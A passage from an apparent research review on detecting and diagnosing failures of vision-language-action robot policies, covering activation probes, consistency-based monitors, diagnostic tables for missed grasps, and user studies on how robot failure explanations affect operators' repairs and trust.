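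Bhardwaj and colleagues do not compare their monitor with a clock alone, but they do apply the same formula to probes on other networks, which gives some idea of what the activations contribute. π0.5's activations gave an AUROC of 0.93, while the activations of Robometer, a model that evaluates robot videos, gave only 0.61 before fine-tuning. The clock was the same in both cases, so the probe's output clearly affects the result. But the activations of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π0.5 is built on, gave 0.88. PaliGemma has never been trained to move a robot, so much of what the monitor detects may be visible in the image and not specific to the policy.

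Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor, which uses named features from a sparse autoencoder, with a rule based on elapsed time. The time rule raised an alarm when an attempt outlasted 95% of the successful ones, which was typically 49 to 158 steps after the failure began. The feature monitor took 10 to 28 steps. Activations can therefore give a much earlier warning than elapsed time, although high AUROC scores for whole attempts don't prove it.

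### Training on failures

SAFE trains a small network to turn the activations of a VLA's last layer into a single failure score. The training data are recorded attempts, each labeled as a success or a failure as a whole, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) adds those timing labels, counting a robot as failing once it stops making meaningful progress.

*SAFE* reports that activations from failing attempts at different tasks gather in the same region, which it calls a "failure zone". In one example, they enter it when the robot drops a pot. This suggests that the detector may pick up something that failures share across tasks. In tests on four combinations of policy and simulator, its average AUROC was 0.81 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on new ones. For OpenVLA alone, it was 0.73 on both. These are respectable results for a detector that takes under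 a millisecond per step, but the clock problem affects them too. In one version of SAFE, the score is a running total that can only rise, and the AUROC is calculated from its highest value in the whole attempt. In use, SAFE reduces the problem by comparing the score with a threshold that changes over time and is set from successful attempts.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognise steps just before a failure, such as a drop or a stall. Within failed attempts, the probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

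That figure is less impressive than it looks, because steps just before a failure are rare. Suppose an attempt has 1,000 steps, of which 30 come just before the failure. A probe that flags 27 of those 30 and only 5% of the rest also flags about 49 ordinary steps, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings are false. Mahato and Ren also report an area of only 0.352 under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged steps are correct. When they set a threshold and ran OpenVLA with an unobstructed camera, the monitor issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 such attempts without the monitor, but an operator would probably soon start ignoring the warnings.

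The 0.972 AUROC also comes from an easy test, because the training and test attempts shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They warn that the probe may be responding to poor image quality or to how far the task has progressed. If so, this probe too would have learned the usual course of events, which here ends in failure.

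### When the robot consistently does the wrong thing

Some monitors check whether the policy's proposed movements are consistent, instead of using its activations. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a policy generate two movements from the same image and instruction, starting from different random numbers. If the two differ by more than a threshold at two decisions in a row, the system makes one small corrective movement and returns control to the policy.

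This signal varies a lot between policies. With the QwenPI policy on LIBERO-Plus, it appeared in 78–100% of failed attempts, depending on how the benchmark had altered the task, and in 9–43% of successful ones. With SmolVLA on a different benchmark, it appeared in only 24% of failures and 8% of successes. Mahato and Ren tested a similar signal on OpenVLA, measuring how much the policy's actions varied when they slightly shifted the image. It was no better than chance (AUROC 0.496) at identifying the steps just before a failure, though they didn't test whether it could predict which attempts would fail.

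Chen and colleagues also describe seven failures that raised no alarm. In one, the robot was told to pick up the black bowl next to the plate but grasped an unintended object. In another, the robot's action did not match its instruction. Both times, the proposed movements continued to agree, because proposals can agree on a wrong movement as closely as on a right one. The other failures included butter placed outside the basket and a bowl caught against a drawer.

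A progress probe could also easily miss that the robot has picked up the wrong object, because the wrong bowl can reach the plate on schedule. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses separate detectors for erratic movement and for steady movement that doesn't solve the task. A vision-language model is used to detect the second problem, so the monitor no longer relies on the policy's own signals.

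Accurate positions don't solve this problem either. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a policy that chose the wrong object but tracked it correctly to a new position, a failure in which every decoded position could be right. The operator needs to know which target the policy chose, and there is some evidence that activations contain this information. When the researchers altered instructions in LIBERO-Goal, the robot often carried out another task from its training. A readout from the model's processing of the image and instruction identified that task in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 using the instruction's wording alone. To show the chosen target, a panel would have to decode what the robot is about to do, which Lu and colleagues' should-move-towards atoms don't do.

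### From detection to diagnosis

Diagnosing a failure requires finding out why an attempt is going wrong, not just detecting that it is. An operator can't do this from a progress score alone, because a score of 0.35 could come from a missed bowl, a jammed drawer or a plate that somebody moved.

Ahmed and colleagues used the same features to detect failures and to diagnose them. On π0.5 in simulation, their monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A language model using the features to name the type of failure was right for only 33% of the failures the monitor had caught. A simple rule applied to the same record was right for 36%, so the language model was not the main problem. They attribute the low accuracy to the policy's action expert, where the task stages that distinguish one type of failure from another are not linearly decodable. Accuracy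 also varied between tasks. With OpenVLA, the diagnosis was right for 9 of 14 failures in LIBERO-Object but only 2 of 19 in LIBERO-Spatial, the bowl-and-plate suite.

They also tested π0.5 on a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The diagnosis was right for 3 of the 8 failures that they could score. The most common error was confusing a lid the robot never grasped with one it grasped but did not place, because features named for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the hand never held it. We can't tell from the features' names why they fired. The policy may have wrongly represented the lid as held, or the features may partly follow the closing of the hand, like the misleading probes for grasped(bowl).

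Other results from the same robot look better overall, but they don't show whether decoded states stay accurate after a failure begins. Linear probes on π0.5's backbone were trained on both successful and failed attempts. They decoded facts about the robot and its objects with a median AUROC of 0.998 on new attempts at the stove task and 0.992 on a cup-stacking task. But the operator stopped the robot about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in failed attempts came after the failure began. A probe could be inaccurate on those frames and still score very well overall. To settle the question, researchers would have to report accuracy on those frames separately.

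### Three causes of a missed grasp

To diagnose a missed grasp, an operator could first check whether the decoded state matches the world and whether the action fits the decoded state. The table below shows an example constructed for this report, which nobody has tested on a robot. In the example, the bowl usually stood 14 cm from the edge of the tabletop during training but now stands 20 cm from it.

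| Real position | Decoded position | Gripper closes at | Does the decoded state match the world? | Does the action fit the decoded state? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 14 cm | 14 cm | No | Yes | Misperception |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 14 cm | Yes | No | Failure to act on correct information |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | Yes | Yes | Physical slip |
| 20 cm | 17 cm | 14 cm | No | No | Unclear |

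In a misperception, the policy represents the bowl in the wrong place and reaches there. In a failure to act on correct information, the policy represents the bowl correctly, but something else, such as a memorised path, sends the arm to where the bowl used to be. In a physical slip, the gripper closes in the right place but the bowl slides out. Human-error research uses "slip" more broadly. If the decoded position is wrong and the arm doesn't reach for that position either, there may be several faults, or the probe may be unreliable.

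The same questions apply to timing. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a gripper that is about to close too early. The decoded state correctly places the gripper away from the bowl, but closing the gripper doesn't fit that state.

*VLAN* (2026) uses a similar two-way comparison for navigation, checking whether a model names the right obstacle and whether its planned movement succeeds. One model named the obstacle correctly but planned a movement that failed in 23.3% of cases. *VLAN* cautions that such cases do not prove that the fault lies in producing the action, because the model might name an obstacle correctly but mislocate it. Lu and colleagues' atoms have the same limitation. On-table(bowl) can be true and correctly decoded while the policy's estimate of the bowl's position is 6 cm off. A two-way table based only on that atom would wrongly rule out misperception.

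An error in the probe can also look like a misperception. Suppose the policy correctly represents the bowl at 20 cm, but a memorised path takes the gripper to 14 cm. The probe was trained on successful attempts, in which the gripper always went to the bowl, so it may have learned to read the gripper's destination instead of the bowl's position. In that case it outputs 14 cm. The decoded state doesn't match the world but the action fits the decoded state, so the table gives "misperception", even though the policy had the right position. A developer who trusted this result might spend weeks improving the policy's vision when the actual fault was the memorised path.

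Training the probe on attempts in which the gripper went to one place while the bowl was in another would reduce this risk. A probe that read the gripper's destination would make errors on those attempts, and training would correct them. Editing the decoded position and checking whether the arm follows would also help.

The table also needs a record of the world that does not come from the probe. With only the decoded panel, an operator can check whether the action fits the decoded state, but that check gives the same result for a misperception and a physical slip. A simulator supplies the bowl's true position. On a physical robot, symbols from a separate camera-based model could be used instead, if the camera can see the object. In three of the eleven lid failures in Ahmed and colleagues' stove task, the robot's hand hid the lid, and the automatic labels were not enough to determine what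 had happened.

The record should preferably also come from a different sensor. If the policy and the camera-based model share a misaligned camera, both may place the bowl at 14 cm when it is at 20 cm. The gripper then closes at 14 cm. Because the decoded state appears to match the world and the action fits the decoded state, the table wrongly gives "physical slip". A second camera could reveal the error. A sensor that measures the gap between the gripper's fingers would at least show that they had closed on nothing.

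## What does an operator need to know to correct a failed manipulation?

The diagnostic table for missed grasps separates misperception from physical slips, but that helps an operator only if it leads to a better response. A fair test of any explanation is whether people who receive it find the cause of the failure and choose a remedy that works.

There seems to be no study in which operators saw facts decoded from a policy's activations, in Lu and colleagues' DIARC interface or any other form. But researchers have tested many other robot explanations on people, and some of these list symbolic facts much as a panel of atoms would. The results of those tests are a reasonable guide to how such a panel might do.

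### Five ways to explain a hidden object

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which information helps people with no training in robotics. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from the table to the counter. Each time, one of six faults stopped it. For example, something hid the object from the camera, the arm could not reach the object, or the navigation controller failed.

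The 70 participants watched each failure in short animations, then named its cause and a remedy. They did this for six failures without help and for twelve more with the kind of explanation assigned to their group. Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved. The table shows what the five groups read when something hid the object, with the longer sentences slightly shortened.

| What the explanation contained | Example |
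|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| The failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| The failed action and its context | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." |
| The last completed action and the failed one | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| All of these | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

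Explanations with context helped people find the cause of a failure more than explanations that only named the failed action, which isn't surprising, since the context more or less states the cause. The results for remedies are more informative. People were clearly better at identifying a remedy when the explanation included either context or the last completed action than when they had no explanation. Das and colleagues recommend including both.

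They also separated faults that people could see in the scene from faults inside the robot's hardware or software. For the invisible faults, the fullest explanation helped people both find the cause and choose the remedy, compared with no explanation. For the visible ones, it clearly helped only with finding the cause. People seem to need the most help with causes that a camera cannot show, which is encouraging for researchers who want to decode a policy's activations.

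However, Das and colleagues already knew the cause of each failure when they wrote the explanations. Their robot also recorded whether each action was running, completed or failed, which a VLA such as OpenVLA does not do.

In a second study, with 41 participants, a neural network wrote the full explanations from the robot's recorded state, which included distances, speeds and the status of each action. The researchers trained ten versions of the network and used the best one. In an office they had not trained on, the ten versions produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average. People did about as well with the network's sentences as with the handwritten ones, but each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

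### Listing every fact can hide the cause

*Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021) offers the closest parallel to a panel of atoms. It trains a network to turn a camera image into a scene graph, a set of relations such as "the credit card is underneath the newspaper" and properties such as "fragile". The images contained 13 objects and about 30 relations on average.

When the robot failed to pick up an object, one version of the system listed every relation involving that object. Another version chose the most relevant one. It compared the relations two at a time, using classifiers trained to predict which better describes the cause of the failure, and gave a point to the winner. Suppose the robot fails to pick up a credit card that is underneath a newspaper, on a desk and near a lamp. "Underneath the newspaper" should win both of its comparisons, so the explanation would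 mention the newspaper and leave out the desk and the lamp.

In a study with 90 participants, the selected relations helped people find the cause significantly more than the full list did. This was true even when the full list was completely accurate and the selected relations contained the network's usual errors, so choosing the right fact mattered more for this task than getting every fact right. But when two things blocked the object at once, only selection from completely accurate facts gave a significant improvement.

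Lu and colleagues' panel covers up to 236 atoms, many more than these lists. It draws attention to atoms that change by colouring them, but when a grasp misses, the important atom doesn't change. If the probe is right, grasped(bowl) was false before the gripper closed and is still false afterwards, so the panel doesn't colour it.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) found a similar preference for selected facts in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. A belief-desire-intention robot stores its reasons as explicit symbols. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted to reach them. Each plan has a trigger, conditions that must hold, and a series of steps.

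In one scenario, a user asks a robot to load the dirty cups into the dishwasher. The robot is standing near the cups but goes to the dishwasher first, because the door is closed and it cannot open it with its hands full. The 33 participants read scenarios like this one and rated six kinds of explanation from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
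|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

A panel of decoded atoms is most like the extensive list of beliefs. People rated that list well above the action alone, so a panel might be better than no explanation, but they preferred seeing only the few facts that mattered.

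Participants rated written scenarios and did not have to repair anything. The robot in those scenarios also behaved sensibly, if unexpectedly, so the ratings may not apply to failures.

A belief-desire-intention robot can pick out the key facts automatically because its plans include explicit conditions. Wang and colleagues collect the conditions of the plans that led to the surprising action and look for the next step that will change one of them. For the dishwasher, the condition is "the door is closed" and the step is "open the door". OpenVLA has no such list of conditions, so somebody would have to supply a plan for each task before a program could shorten the panel this way.

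### Knowing what is wrong and knowing what to do

An operator could fully understand a failure and still not know how to fix it. Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova tested this in *A Tale of Two Suggestions* with 200 online participants who acted as remote operators. A robot in a mock apartment had to bring a cup to the couch but faced a problem, such as the cup being in another room or hidden by a jug. Participants had up to 20 turns to finish the task. On each turn, they chose one of 17 actions and watched a video of the robot carrying it out. They could also choose what they thought the problem was from a list of 11.

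Each participant received suggested diagnoses, recommended actions, both, or neither. Recommended actions clearly raised the share of people who solved the problem, with or without diagnoses. Diagnoses alone had no clear effect on that share, though they did help people understand the problem. With fully accurate diagnoses, the typical participant identified a correct problem 86% of the time but chose the best action only 50% of the time. With fully accurate action recommendations, the typical participant chose the best action 76% of the time, and all 20 people in that group completed the task.

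Banerjee and colleagues could recommend the best action because they had mapped every state the robot could reach and knew the shortest route to the goal. Nobody has such a map for a VLA in a real kitchen. They also note that experts might benefit more from a diagnosis than their untrained participants did, but a display that shows only a diagnosis leaves out the recommended action, which helped these participants most.

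People in the same room as the robot may need specific instructions too. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people filled a shelf with a robot arm that sometimes failed. When the arm could not reach an object's place on the shelf, the shortest explanation was "I can't place the object", followed by "Place it for me". A medium version added the cause, that the destination was out of the arm's reach. The longest version also gave the last completed action and asked the person to put the object on the part of the shelf the robot could not reach.

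In the first round, 18% of people who heard the shortest version put the object in the right place, compared with 61% of those who heard the longest. Many of those who failed may have understood that the robot needed help but put the object on the wrong shelf. The longest version differed from the shortest in both its explanation and its request, so the more specific request may account for much of the difference in success.

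More information did not always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 82% of people succeeded with the shortest version, 55% with the medium one and 97% with the longest. The groups that heard the two shorter versions had only 11 people each, so the lower rate for the medium version could be partly chance. When the robot failed to pick something up, nearly everyone knew to hand it over, whatever the robot said.

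People's success differed significantly between the three versions, but their satisfaction with the explanations did not. This is a good reason to be careful with studies that only collect ratings.

Khanna and colleagues also studied repeated failures. Some participants heard the longest explanation in the first of four rounds and the shortest in the other three. By the last round, they put 64% of the out-of-reach objects in the right place, compared with 18% for participants who heard only the shortest explanation and 73% for those who always heard the longest. The study was too small to confirm that the first group did better than those who heard only the shortest. Still, an operator who sees the same failure every day may well need the full explanation only the first few times.

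### From 236 atoms to one message

These results suggest a message with four parts: the last completed step, the failed step, the cause and a suggested remedy. For the missed grasp in the diagnostic table, for example, the cause is that the gripper closes 14 cm from the edge of the table, where the bowl usually stands, but the bowl is now 20 cm from the edge.

A program could produce such a message from Lu and colleagues' 236 atoms by first keeping only those that involve the bowl or the plate named in the instruction. It would then need a list of the task's steps (reach, grasp, lift, carry, place) and the atoms that each step should change. For example, a successful grasp should make grasped(bowl) true, so if the gripper has closed and grasped(bowl) is still false, the program has found the failed step, and the message needs only that one atom.

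The operator could then read:

The gripper closed where the bowl usually stands and missed it, because the bowl is 6 cm farther from the table's edge than usual. The operator should move the bowl back to its usual place and try again, then take over by remote control if the gripper misses again.

Nobody has tested this message on operators. The table shows where each part would have to come from.

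| Part of the message | What a program needs to write it | Can Lu and colleagues' probes supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Last completed step: the gripper moved to the bowl's usual place | The arm's position log and a record of where the bowl stood in training | No |
| Failed step: it closed but missed the bowl | The state of the gripper and whether it holds the bowl | Partly, through grasped(bowl), if the probe is right during failures |
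| Cause: the bowl is 6 cm farther from the edge | The positions of the bowl and the gripper | No, because the atoms contain no distances |
| Remedy: move the bowl back, then take over | A list of repairs that have worked for this kind of failure | No |

The probes can help with only one of the four parts, and a sensor that measures the gap between the gripper's fingers could probably do that more reliably. If the probe has learned to track when the gripper closes, the message will wrongly report a successful grasp.

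A position probe like the one in ProbeAct could in principle identify the cause of a failure, but ProbeAct's errors in failed attempts were too large for it to detect a 6 cm gap reliably. A depth camera would be better as long as the arm doesn't block its view.

The message also leaves out whether a misperception or a memorised path sent the gripper to the wrong place. An operator can ignore this difference if moving the bowl back works in both cases. Moving it back would probably work for a memorised path, which ends where the bowl usually stands. If the fault is a misaligned camera, the gripper will probably miss again, and the last sentence of the message covers that case. A developer needs to know the difference to prevent the failure from recurring, so the decoded position belongs in a log for developers even if operators never see it.

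Decoding could add more when the message is about a wrong target. Suppose the robot is about to reach for the wrong one of the two black bowls. A readout of the policy's chosen task, like the one in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, might reveal this before the arm has moved far. The operator could then read "The robot is heading for the bowl in the drawer, not the one beside the ramekin" in time to stop the arm. Such a message would sometimes be wrong, but a brief stop does little harm.

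### Explanations that improve the next demonstration

When an operator's corrections become training data, they can improve the policy as well as the current attempt. An explanation might help operators give more useful corrections.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. The robot uses a scoring rule learned from demonstrations, not a VLA, and chooses movements that score well. The rule had four parts: keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, keep away from the laptop and keep away from people. The first demonstrations had taught the robot too little about one of these.

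Each participant then gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for them. In another, it first showed how it would currently move. In the third, it named what it was uncertain about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The researchers trained the robot on the new demonstrations and scored the movements it then preferred on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot had named what it was uncertain about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot had only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it had first shown how it would move.

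Being able to watch for the problem made no measurable difference to people, but having the robot name one feature out of four produced a small gain. That gain didn't come from the robot's sentence alone. When the robot named a feature, the researchers assumed that people were attending to it and gave the new demonstrations extra weight for that feature. The sentence also always named the right feature.

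For the black bowl, the equivalent message would be that the policy relies too little on the bowl's position. An operator could then record demonstrations with the bowl in many places. Detecting this problem requires tests in which researchers move the bowl or edit the activations. A panel of correctly decoded positions would, if anything, suggest that the policy relies on the bowl's position enough.

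### When to explain, and to whom

An explanation that arrives before a failure gives the operator a chance to prevent it. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to fetch a screw and put it in a tray. In some videos, the robot explained a failure after it happened, for example by saying "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". In others, small programs kept checking the robot's assumptions, such as whether the camera image was up to date. When a check failed, the robot said what was wrong and which step it would therefore be unable to do.

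Viewers rated the early explanations as more understandable and better timed, and they had more trust in the robot that gave them. But the early explanations also gave more information than "Not able to detect screw," which leaves open whether the screw is too far away or something is blocking the camera. Those problems need different help. The ratings can't separate the benefit of the timing from that of the better reason.

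Too many explanations can be a nuisance. In Wang and colleagues' survey, each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise roughly tripled the odds that a person wanted an explanation. An operator would probably want a message when the robot misses the bowl, but not constant updates while it works normally. Lu and colleagues' panel, however, updates throughout the task.

Love, Bermejo and colleagues, in *When to Explain*, found that even these preferences can change. They took a robot that fetches objects into the homes of eight people with an average age of 82. At home, the participants generally wanted short explanations, but after failures they wanted to hear causes they could do something about, such as an obstacle they could go and look at. Six of them later discussed the robot in two groups. One group now liked longer explanations because the talking was company. The other wanted no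 explanations at all, even after failures. These people were the robot's users, not its operators, but their answers show that a single survey of preferences can settle little.

Operators also have to decide whether to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. They could redirect it once in each of four tunnels. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, usually because the robot had visibly stopped or come close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself.

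The robot explored about as much after novices' interventions as it did with no help, but significantly more after interventions by people with intermediate or high experience. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with anyone's help. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence from 1 to 10, novices averaged 7.0, the five experts 6.8, and people with intermediate experience 4.2.

Manipulation differs from driving through tunnels, but a VLA can also recover from a missed grasp by trying again. A novice who saw grasped(bowl) flash red might take over from a robot that was about to succeed. For that operator, the most useful message may be that the robot usually recovers from this on its own. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help when it needed it. A VLA that outputs only movements cannot do this, so developers would have to add that ability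 to the system.

Some of what an operator needs to know is available before the robot starts. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real test results from three robot models, including OpenVLA. Before each of 16 tasks, online participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of typical failures, such as picking up the wrong object. Most people rated both as useful. Of the two, only success rates made people more comfortable with letting the robot try. Only a success rate for the task itself helped them predict whether the attempt would succeed, and even then they were right 62% of the time.

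An operator who knows that a robot succeeds 70% of the time still can't tell beforehand which attempts will fail. Decoding the policy's activations might provide that warning, which test results cannot. A list of typical failures could still help an operator know what to watch for. Participants also asked how badly the robot might fail and whether it could recover, which test reports seldom mention.

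### Trusting an explanation that is wrong

All of this assumes that the explanation is right. An explanation generated from sentence templates reads just as fluently when it gives the wrong cause, so an operator can't detect the error from the wording.

Das and Chernova found by accident that an explanation can harm people's understanding of a failure when the system can't express the real cause. For comparison, they gave some participants explanations from the earlier system, which could only name simple causes to do with an object's position. When the robot had failed because of a property of the object, this system gave a cause that didn't apply. A panel of atoms could mislead operators in a similar way. If no atom covers the real cause, such as an object's weight, an operator may blame whichever atom happened to change.

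Banerjee and colleagues deliberately gave some groups wrong suggestions at the 2nd and 12th actions, which they called 90% accuracy. Other groups received wrong suggestions at the 2nd, 5th, 12th and 15th actions, which the researchers called 80% accuracy. People solved fewer problems at 90% accuracy than at either 100% or 80%. The researchers think people at 90% trusted the advice too much. Those at 80% may have seen enough errors to start checking it.

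The percentages overstate the accuracy of the advice for many participants. The shortest solutions to the problems took three to seven actions. Somebody who finished in five would have received wrong advice once in the "90%" group and twice in the "80%" group, so the advice they received was 80% or 60% accurate, respectively.

People sensibly became less willing to accept suggested diagnoses as accuracy fell, but their willingness to follow recommended actions did not clearly change. This is worrying because recommended actions are also the most helpful kind of advice. The drop at 90% seemed to disappear when people also received diagnoses, perhaps because a diagnosis gives them something to check the recommendation against. This apparent disappearance is only an impression from the graphs, since the statistical analysis did not test the combination. Both kinds of advice were also always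 wrong at the same moments, so the study can't show whether a correct diagnosis would protect people from a bad recommendation.

Current diagnoses of VLA failures are much less accurate than this. For example, an operator who believed every diagnosis from Ahmed and colleagues' system would be wrong most of the time. It would be safer to state as fact only what sensors have measured ("the gripper closed on nothing") and to mark the cause as a guess or leave it out. Operators can be too confident even when the numbers they see are accurate. When Sheidlower and colleagues' participants felt most confident that the robot would succeed, its stated success rate averaged only about 76%.

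### Crowd workers and trained operators

Most of the people in these studies were unfamiliar with the robot. Das's two studies and Banerjee and colleagues' study recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks, and each participant spent about 20 to 40 minutes on the study. Das's studies also excluded anyone who got every answer right before seeing an explanation. An operator who supervises one robot for months will know how it usually behaves, and Jiang and colleagues' results show how much experience can change what people do.

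The failures were also more clear-cut than a VLA's, because researchers had planned nearly all of them and each had a known cause and remedy. In the studies by Das, Khanna and their colleagues, the robot also stopped when it failed, so people knew something was wrong. A VLA that misses the bowl may carry on to the plate with an empty gripper, and the operator has to notice this before an explanation of the cause can help. Banerjee and colleagues' participants could take as long as they liked over each action, while an operator may have only seconds.

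Some of these differences may favor a panel of atoms. Long lists did badly with people who saw each scene once and had no reason to learn the vocabulary. A trained operator might learn which four or five atoms to watch for each task and read them at a glance, as pilots do with their instruments. Testing this would require operators to use the panel for weeks with a policy whose failures are not scripted.
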